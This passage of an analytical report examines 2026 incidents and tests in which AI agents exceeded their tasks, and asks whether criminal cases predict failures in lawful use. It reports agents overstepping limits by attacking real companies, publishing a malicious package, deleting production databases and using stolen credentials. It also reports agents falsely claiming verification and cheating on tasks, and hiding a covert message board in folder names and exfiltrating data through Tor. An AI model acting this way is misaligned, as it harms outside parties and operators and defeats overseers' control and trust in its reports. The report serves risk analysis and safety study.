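These shares are poor estimates of what a new run would produce, because the runs influenced one another. In public messages on GitHub, one agent offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore reflect the spread of one idea more than nine separate decisions.

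The instructions were also faulty. In several runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. No one had told them to leave real people alone. According to the technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), "clearer instruction" might have prevented the behaviour. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.

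The attack on the GitHub project was overreach by unwanted means, not delegated discretion, even though nothing prohibited it. AISI wanted the agent to solve the challenge, but would have rejected a plan to deceive a volunteer programmer. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The timing affects how worrying the behaviour is, but not whether it was overreach.

The behaviour lasted from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then a maintainer had rejected the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being careful. AISI lost control in the broad sense for about three days, but it could easily stop the agents once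 it noticed.

### Seven runs at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had left a test and broken into another company, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in six of those runs. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) raised the count to four incidents in seven runs, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

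All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had mistakenly left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real | Known effects |
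|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into other parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment | Unauthorized access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognized that the company was real and continued | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
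| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation | 15 systems ran the package; the agent entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped | Unauthorized access |

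The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package after about an hour, but apparently nobody traced it to a test. The earliest incident, in January 2026, went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic could have stopped any of these runs but didn't know it needed to.

Incidents turned up in six of the 141,006 archived runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of those runs probably never combined an open connection with an assigned target that Claude couldn't reach, so the rate doesn't show how Claude behaves when both are present. Anthropic later created the conditions for an incident in a simulated exercise that had no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

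The main dispute is whether the agents misunderstood their situation. In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude had attacked real systems believing they were part of the exercise. If that were right, Claude would have been following its orders with false information from its operator, and the mistake would be mostly Anthropic's.

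Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that argument. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. When the evidence made a simulation less likely, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility of real harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, which saw the computer's responses one at a time without the rest of the session, were much more likely to recognize a real system. This suggests that pursuing the task had biased how Mythos 5 read the evidence. Anthropic now calls the behaviour biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets basing strong claims about what Claude believed on what it wrote.

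The same method cast doubt on the one encouraging case, in which the internal research model stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted it around that point, the model continued the attack in most of the new attempts, so the decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. It had assumed that the real company was in scope because it could reach the company from the exercise, so a clear statement of scope might well have prevented that incident, but probably not the one with Mythos 5.

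Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the least biased reasoning of Anthropic's production models on a separate test, which fits their lower rate of harmful actions in the simulated exercise. Before taking such actions, they always stated that the environment was simulated. This was correct, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

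The incident that prompted Anthropic's search did more damage and involved many agents at once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing an unreleased research model, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a given piece of software to retrieve a secret answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Their one connection to the outside was Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages.

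The agents used this service as a message board by hiding notes in folder names. They also found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. From July 10, they used other people's accidentally published passwords to get into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They thought it might hold solutions to their problems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

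Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their problem, but they had concluded from ExploitGym's public description that the grader would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. This is good evidence that the agents went furthest when they were stuck. The figures can't be used to estimate how likely a stuck agent is to attack somebody, because they are counts of problems, not runs.

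Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. When it announced the attack on July 16, it did not yet know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). On July 19, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to the agents, and it connected them to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI had missed several chances to intervene earlier. An internal team saw an agent use the message board in late May. On June 27, staff investigated an alert and found agents using Artifactory to leave messages and reach other systems, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. By July 4, heavy agent activity had knocked out the service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents rebuilt their message board within about a day.

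This was overreach by almost any standard, since OpenAI had deliberately blocked internet access and communication between agents. It was also loss of control in the broad sense, and it came closer to the strict sense than any criminal case. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and regained internet access after OpenAI's first repairs. But OpenAI then stopped the test runs and isolated the research model's weights.

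Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Another hesitated because Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent that posted the message had no authority to approve the action, but the hesitating agent treated it as permission. An agent working alone can't fail in this way. Such failures also make it harder to determine what an operator intended, because an agent may be following an order that did not come from its operator.

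### When the task had nothing to do with hacking

All of these tests asked the agents to hack something. Evidence from 2026 greatly weakens the objection that an agent in a hacking contest may simply interpret the contest too broadly, and that an agent doing office work would never do this.

In March the security company Irregular published experiments in which agents did routine work for a fictional company. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* lists their duties as document research, writing assistance and backup maintenance. *AI agents spontaneously turn to cyberattacks when given business tasks* (2026) describes one of the three scenarios, in which an agent researching an internal document was denied access. The lead agent told it to get around the restriction, and it found a secret key in the company's software and used it to forge an administrator's login. The prompts had not mentioned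 hacking. The company existed only on Irregular's network, so nobody outside the experiment could be harmed. Irregular calls the network a proof of concept, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often to expect it.

OpenAI's technical report describes a case from real training in which an agent received a spreadsheet task on May 8 that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to attack Artifactory to reach the files, but it failed and harmed nobody. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left the first note asking other agents for help, so the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack began at least partly with office work.

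In September, outsiders found that similar agents had reached real websites. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes The New York Times on four incidents from May and June in which OpenAI's agents turned to hacking during "relatively mundane data collection". Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI oversight, identified three of them. Hensley's *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (2026) lists the targets as the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data platform Data USA, Australia's Medicare statistics service and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

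Only the intrusion into the Medicare service on June 18 is known to have succeeded. The agent reached aggregate spending figures and some files that were not public. Nolan (2026) adds in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that it could also write to file servers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The Australian government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI on September 10, nearly three months later.

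Transluce could see the agents because they had sent requests through public services to get around websites' restrictions. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of two of these services, a website scanner and a Portuguese web archive. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that holds school statistics, including one crude, unsuccessful attempt to break in. The department saw no effect on its services. Of another 899 requests, sent to Canada's national library and archives, 13 carried attacks, all of which apparently failed. Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute those to OpenAI.

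The requests to the Department of Education also help identify the task. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those matched one question in a public benchmark for web research. The question is which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students harassed over race. Someone was probably grading the agents on whether they found the answer.

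Most of the evidence about these incidents points to OpenAI's own training and testing, though news reports sometimes present them as accidents in everyday use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that a research model entered the Medicare service. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a review of agents' internet use "during training and evaluation". The tasks were ordinary, but no customer had asked for the data, and OpenAI's usual protections for customers may not have been running.

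We can't calculate a rate from the Transluce records because they cover only agents that used particular services, and because one question can generate thousands of requests. But Transluce did find similar activity from March 6, two months before the earliest precursor OpenAI had described. According to Nolan, it also found activity on September 16 and possibly September 20, a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls. If those agents were also OpenAI's, stopping the July test runs did not end the problem.

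### Coding agents at work

Evidence about deployed agents is less dramatic but closer to what most users will encounter. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI estimated how it would behave as a coding agent for the company's own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue from the openings of real coding sessions. Another model simulated the tools' responses so that nothing real could break. A monitor then graded the last turn from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour.

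Level 3 is close to this report's definition of overreach. It covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI has never observed in GPT-5.6 Sol.

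The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of the model. But its staff often use the highest reasoning settings, which seem to make the model more persistent, so the rates may not hold for customers.

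The system card describes three cases from internal use:

- A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. It could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later admitted that unsaved work might be gone. It stopped when the user objected.
- A job could not read its files in cloud storage. The user had asked the agent to keep the job running, and it searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine. Nobody had permitted this. The summary mentions no damage.
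- The agent wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. It admitted the truth only after somebody challenged it.

The first agent did more than its task, the second used unwanted methods, and the third gave a false report. Each had an ordinary instruction from a user, and no thief, contest or unreachable flag was involved.

A destructive mistake outside the laboratory can do much more harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials failed. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. Crane had not asked it to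 delete anything. The agent's overreach harmed the operator and the customers who relied on the data.

Hyrax (2026) reports a similar loss with GPT-5.6 Sol. Bruno Lemos, a developer at the software company Unlayer, posted a screenshot in which the agent said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and so cleared his production database. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the screenshot and the agent's own explanation. If the explanation is right, the agent botched a task Lemos wanted done, since running tests is a normal part of programming.

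Neither case can be used to estimate a failure rate, because the total number of runs is unknown. Developers run coding agents an enormous number of times, and they are much more likely to post about a lost database than about a run without problems. The gym booking of August 2026 has the same limitation. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, adds that the agent in that case could not restore the stranger it had removed from the waiting list, and that the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

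In several of the coding cases, as in the attacks on Hugging Face and in Irregular's fictional company, an agent could not finish its task by the permitted route. It then found and used credentials that had been left exposed and that it was never meant to have.

### Lawful and criminal cases side by side

The table below sorts the best documented cases by the kind of departure. The last row covers unauthorized cooperation between agents, which appeared clearly only in the tests. In the row for refusals, Anthropic's research model departed from its literal task but not from what its operator wanted, because Anthropic was glad that it stopped. The criminal, however, wanted his agent to carry on.

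| Departure | Lawful case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Widened the task | GPT-5.6 Sol cleared three virtual machines that the user had not named | Suspected only: the password attempts at the Monterrey water utility, and the databases the JadePuffer agent deleted |
| Used unwanted means | An agent in AISI's test tried to deceive a software maintainer | None proven |
| Botched the task | GPT-5.6 Sol apparently ran destructive tests on Lemos's live database | Claude made an Australian utility's firewall unreachable |
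| Harmed the operator | Cursor deleted PocketOS's database and backups | The DeepSeek agent exposed its operator's home directory |
| Reported falsely | GPT-5.6 Sol recorded an equation as verified when it was not | Claude gave the state-linked GTG-1002 group invented findings |
| Refused or stopped | Anthropic's research model ended an attack after concluding that the target was real | Claude stopped at a live production system, until the operator opened a new session |
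| Cooperated with other agents without permission | OpenAI's agents shared passwords and attack methods on a hidden message board | None known |

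## Whether criminal incidents predict failures in lawful use

Nearly every kind of departure seen or suspected in criminal cases also has a counterpart in lawful use. A thief's session log may therefore give companies that run the same software an early warning, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues. Before acting on such a warning, a company should ask whether the failure came from something it shares with the thief.

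### The argument for transfer

Criminals mostly use the same closed commercial models as office workers, often in the same frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Like many lawful users, they type a broad goal and let the agent work out the steps. They also switch off approvals, as lawful users do in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. If a failure comes from any of these shared features, it should appear in both criminal and lawful use.

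A criminal incident helps predict failures in lawful use only if the same cause could arise there. When a criminal's agent ruins a database, the cause may be the model or a cleanup routine that only a criminal would need. An investigator has to find the cause before drawing any lesson for companies.

Two incidents from 2026 fit the argument well. In one, the DeepSeek agent exposed its operator's home directory. In the other, GPT-5.6 had by mid-July deleted the files of several lawful users who ran it in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the model had most often tried to redefine the computer's home folder as a temporary one and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. One of the users, the AI investor Matt Shumer, reported that a sub-agent wiped most of his home directory during a cleanup task (AI Incident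 Database, *Incident 1671*).

The DeepSeek agent and GPT-5.6 ran in different frameworks, for operators with very different aims, but both could reach the whole home folder and both mishandled it. Sottiaux said the deletions were most common when users had enabled full access without a sandbox or automatic review. Confining the agent to a working folder would have prevented the loss in both cases. This similarity is the best evidence that criminal incidents predict failures in lawful use, and it suggests that permissions mattered more than the operator's purpose.

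### Where criminal use differs

Criminals choose models for different reasons than companies do. The DeepSeek agent's operator had also set up four other Chinese models and tried Claude Code and Codex. Unit 42 thinks Western providers' controls probably pushed the operator towards the most permissive model. A company is more likely to choose a model for the quality of its work. This difference matters because some models overstep more often than others. In the UK institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, while five other models never did.

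But a permissive model doesn't necessarily exceed its orders more often. The models that went furthest beyond their orders in the tests came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which train their models to refuse harmful requests. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same framework. METR could count only the cheating it detected, so a model that hides its cheating better could rank lower. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which makes the unflattering result easier to believe. Criminals who settle for a weaker model probably see more blunders than a company would, but less of the determined rule-breaking that strong models have shown, so a forecast based on their cases would overestimate a company's blunders and underestimate the rule-breaking.

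Turning off approvals can also leave a criminal's agent with fewer safeguards than an office worker's. Approval prompts run on the user's computer, but AI companies can screen requests on their servers too. Unit 42 points out that changing the settings on the computer leaves those server controls in place. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids the server controls.

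The test incidents raise a similar objection because, as CTV News notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all ran their tests without some of the usual safeguards. It quotes Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that ChatGPT or Claude would not accidentally break into the FBI for an ordinary user. He may well be right, since nearly all the documented attacks on strangers come from crime, testing or training. But his point doesn't apply to the deleted home folders, because those users were running a released product. A filter that looks for hacking is also unlikely to stop an agent from deleting its own user's files. Missing safeguards would therefore make a forecast based on criminal cases too high for attacks on outsiders, but would affect a forecast of destructive mistakes much less.

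Differences in access, however, make criminal incidents understate the risk of failures in lawful use. A criminal's agent has to steal most of its access to other people's systems, while a company often gives its agent access in advance. PocketOS's agent could delete the live database because it found a working token that the company itself had left in a file.

In *The OpenAI agents didn't go rogue. They went out of scope, together*, Potter describes an AI-assisted support tool that Meta had connected to account recovery on Instagram. Another part of the system failed to check that the email address a person supplied belonged to the account, and attackers used this to take over accounts. Meta later disclosed that 20,225 accounts were affected. The AI tool reportedly worked as designed, so this was not overreach. But the public could send requests to a system with power over other people's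 accounts. This is rarely true of a criminal's agent, so a forecast based on criminal cases would miss most of this risk.

Criminals often give their agents more reckless instructions than lawful users do. One operator told his agents never to wait for a person, and another told his to exhaust every possibility. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could be more prone to going too far when its standing instructions emphasized persistence. It also found that the model read instructions too permissively, assuming that an action was allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited it. Criminals prohibit very little, so their agents will probably overreach more often than a careful company's agents. A lawful user who tells an agent to keep going until the job is done takes on some of the same risk.

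Criminals also ask for harm, so anyone who counts an obedient agent's thefts as failures will expect far too many failures in an office.

The environment matters because many of the worst departures began when a permitted step failed. Claude made the Australian firewall unreachable after the normal way of changing its settings failed. UK AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. An agent attacking a defended network meets such obstacles more often than one editing a company's own code, so the failure rate per session should be higher in criminal use. But a lawful agent that lacks a file or a working password may behave much as a criminal's agent would. A company could learn more by counting how often its own agents get stuck than by collecting criminals' logs.

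An unskilled operator makes it harder to tell what caused a failure. Scholes reports that JadePuffer's operator looked distinctly unskilled, so the missing key may reflect a bad instruction as much as a bad agent. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, quoted by CTV News, makes a broader objection: "AI is just the tool." If people direct the attacks, the attacks are mainly evidence of what people do, which is true of most of the harm but not of overreach. Skill protects lawful users less than one might expect. Shumer, Lemos and Crane all build or invest in software, and all three reported losing files or data to coding agents. A forecast from criminal cases is probably somewhat too high because of the difference in skill, but the error may be small.

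Accountability affects what happens after a failure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI responded to a handful of deletions by updating its documentation, steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. Criminals can't easily ask a vendor to fix a fault that appeared during a break-in, and they have less reason to fix one that harms only their victims. The same fault should therefore last longer in criminal use, so an old criminal case may overstate the current risk to customers. But customers harmed by a company's agent can hold the company responsible, so a rare failure may harm the company more than it would a criminal.

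These biases affect different failures, so they don't cancel each other out. Forecasts based on criminal cases are probably too high for attacks on strangers, which depend on bad orders and missing safeguards, and too low for damage to the operator's own business, because companies give their agents more to damage. Nobody has measured either bias, so a company can't correct for them numerically.

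### Whether criminals met these failures first

Most of these failures appeared in lawful use before they appeared in criminal use, so the criminal cases mostly would not have served as early warnings. The table compares the earliest dated cases considered here, though earlier ones may exist on both sides.

| Departure | Criminal case | Lawful or laboratory case | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
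| Overreach, by widening the task or using unwanted means | January 2026, suspected only: password attempts at the Monterrey water utility | July 2025: Replit's coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes | Lawful |
| Botched work | March or April 2026: bandcampro's agent lost track of an intrusion | March 2026: Codex apparently deleted files outside a user's project | Too close to tell |
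| Harm to the operator | Between May and July 2026: the DeepSeek agent exposed its operator's home directory | July 2025: the same Replit deletion | Lawful |
| False report | September 2025: Claude gave GTG-1002 invented findings | July 2025: Replit's agent wrongly said the data could not be restored | Lawful |
| Unauthorized cooperation | None known | May 2026: OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes | Laboratory |

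The Replit case rests on the account of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who said he had told the agent to change nothing. That instruction makes the case a clearer example of overreach than anything investigators have found in criminals' logs. The incident happened a month before Anthropic described the extortionist who had switched off Claude Code's confirmations.

Neither date for botched work is probably the earliest case, because agents have made mistakes for as long as people have used them. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a forum post about the March deletion, begins by confirming an earlier report of the same problem. The user was running GPT-5.4 with full access and lost files from the desktop and several other folders. The post doesn't establish the cause. It appeared more than three months before the JadePuffer agent deleted its victim's databases,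 in an attack that CyberScoop dates to late June. The table leaves out refusals because chatbots were refusing requests before criminals had agents.

Lawful users probably encountered these failures first because they far outnumber criminals and were already using the same products. Criminals may still be the first to encounter failures that occur only under conditions companies avoid. Symantec's decoy captured a design for an agent that would run for up to 100,000 steps on a stranger's model. If runs that long fail in ways that shorter runs don't, a criminal could easily discover those failures before a bank does.

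The public may also hear about a criminal case sooner than a similar failure in lawful use, even when the lawful one happened first. Sysdig published its account of JadePuffer within days of the attack, while Anthropic's earliest test incident went unnoticed for about seven months. When companies don't notice or disclose a failure, criminals' leaked logs can provide the first public warning. When agents delete files, users' complaints appear just as quickly and come directly from lawful use.

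### What one incident reveals about a rate

Even a failure that clearly carries over may be common or extremely rare, and a single published case does little to distinguish the two. Suppose 10,000 agent sessions take place out of public view, each with the same independent chance *p* of an incident. The probability of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>

This comes to 86% if *p* is 0.02% and nearly 100% if *p* is 0.2%. Suppose somebody publishes a case whenever at least one incident has occurred. A published case is then only about 1.16 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely should, after seeing a case, give the higher one a probability of about 54%, which is a small change given that one rate is ten times the other.

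The reader usually doesn't know the number of sessions either. If there were a million sessions, a rate of 0.0002% would also give an 86% chance of at least one incident. The same headline could therefore come from rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Knowing how many sessions were watched makes a huge difference. If investigators had watched all 10,000 sessions and found exactly one incident, the result would favour the lower rate by more than six million to 1, because a rate of 0.2% should have produced about twenty incidents. The published case is so uninformative because nobody saw the other 9,999 sessions.

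The UK institute did see all of its runs. Agents went out of scope in 10 of 122, and the other 112 stayed within it. To compare a true rate of 8% with one of 1%, we multiply together how much better the first rate predicts each run:

(0.08 / 0.01)<sup>10</sup> × (0.92 / 0.99)<sup>112</sup> ≈ 290,000

The runs were not independent, because some agents reused an earlier agent's accounts. If they had been, the result would favour a rate of 8% over 1% by about 290,000 to 1. In the most extreme case, the first of the nine bad Mythos 5 runs would have led to the other eight. Removing those eight leaves 2 independent bad runs in 114, and the same calculation then favours 1% over 8% by about 58 to 1. The true odds probably lie between these extremes, but the evidence for 8% is clearly much weaker than the first figure suggests. An average over seven models is also a poor guide to any one of them.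 The five models with no bad runs had only 44 runs between them, so their true rate could still be 6%.

The same problem affects counts of incidents across companies. Potter reports that a Meta model also reached the internet by mistake during a test and exploited a flaw in someone else's service. Meta's test and the ones in which Anthropic's models attacked real organizations all involved the security company Irregular. The open internet connections may have had a common cause, so the two companies' incidents may not be independent evidence of how often test environments fail.

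The closest thing to a published failure rate for lawful coding agents comes from OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's sessions. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, reads the chart as showing severe circumvention of restrictions in about 0.25% of cases. If every session carried that risk independently, a team that ran 1,000 sessions would have about a 92% chance of at least one such incident. thezvi treats the figure as a lower bound because users don't always discover what happened. But OpenAI's monitor graded the sessions, not users, so any undercount depends on how much the monitor missed. The monitor also graded only the last turn, and a long session offers many more chances to go wrong. The rate among customers could be higher or lower. Even so, OpenAI's figure is a better basis for forecasts about coding agents than any number of criminal cases, because the total number of runs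 behind those cases is unknown.

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, and often how it happens. UK AISI describes the behaviour in its own incident only as "possible, sustained, and new", and cannot yet say how likely it is in other settings. That is enough for some decisions, such as keeping an agent out of folders it has no reason to use, because the precaution takes little effort and the mechanism is clear. But a company needs a failure rate to decide whether the time saved by removing approvals is worth the expected damage. To get one, it would have to count its own sessions, including the ones in which nothing went wrong.
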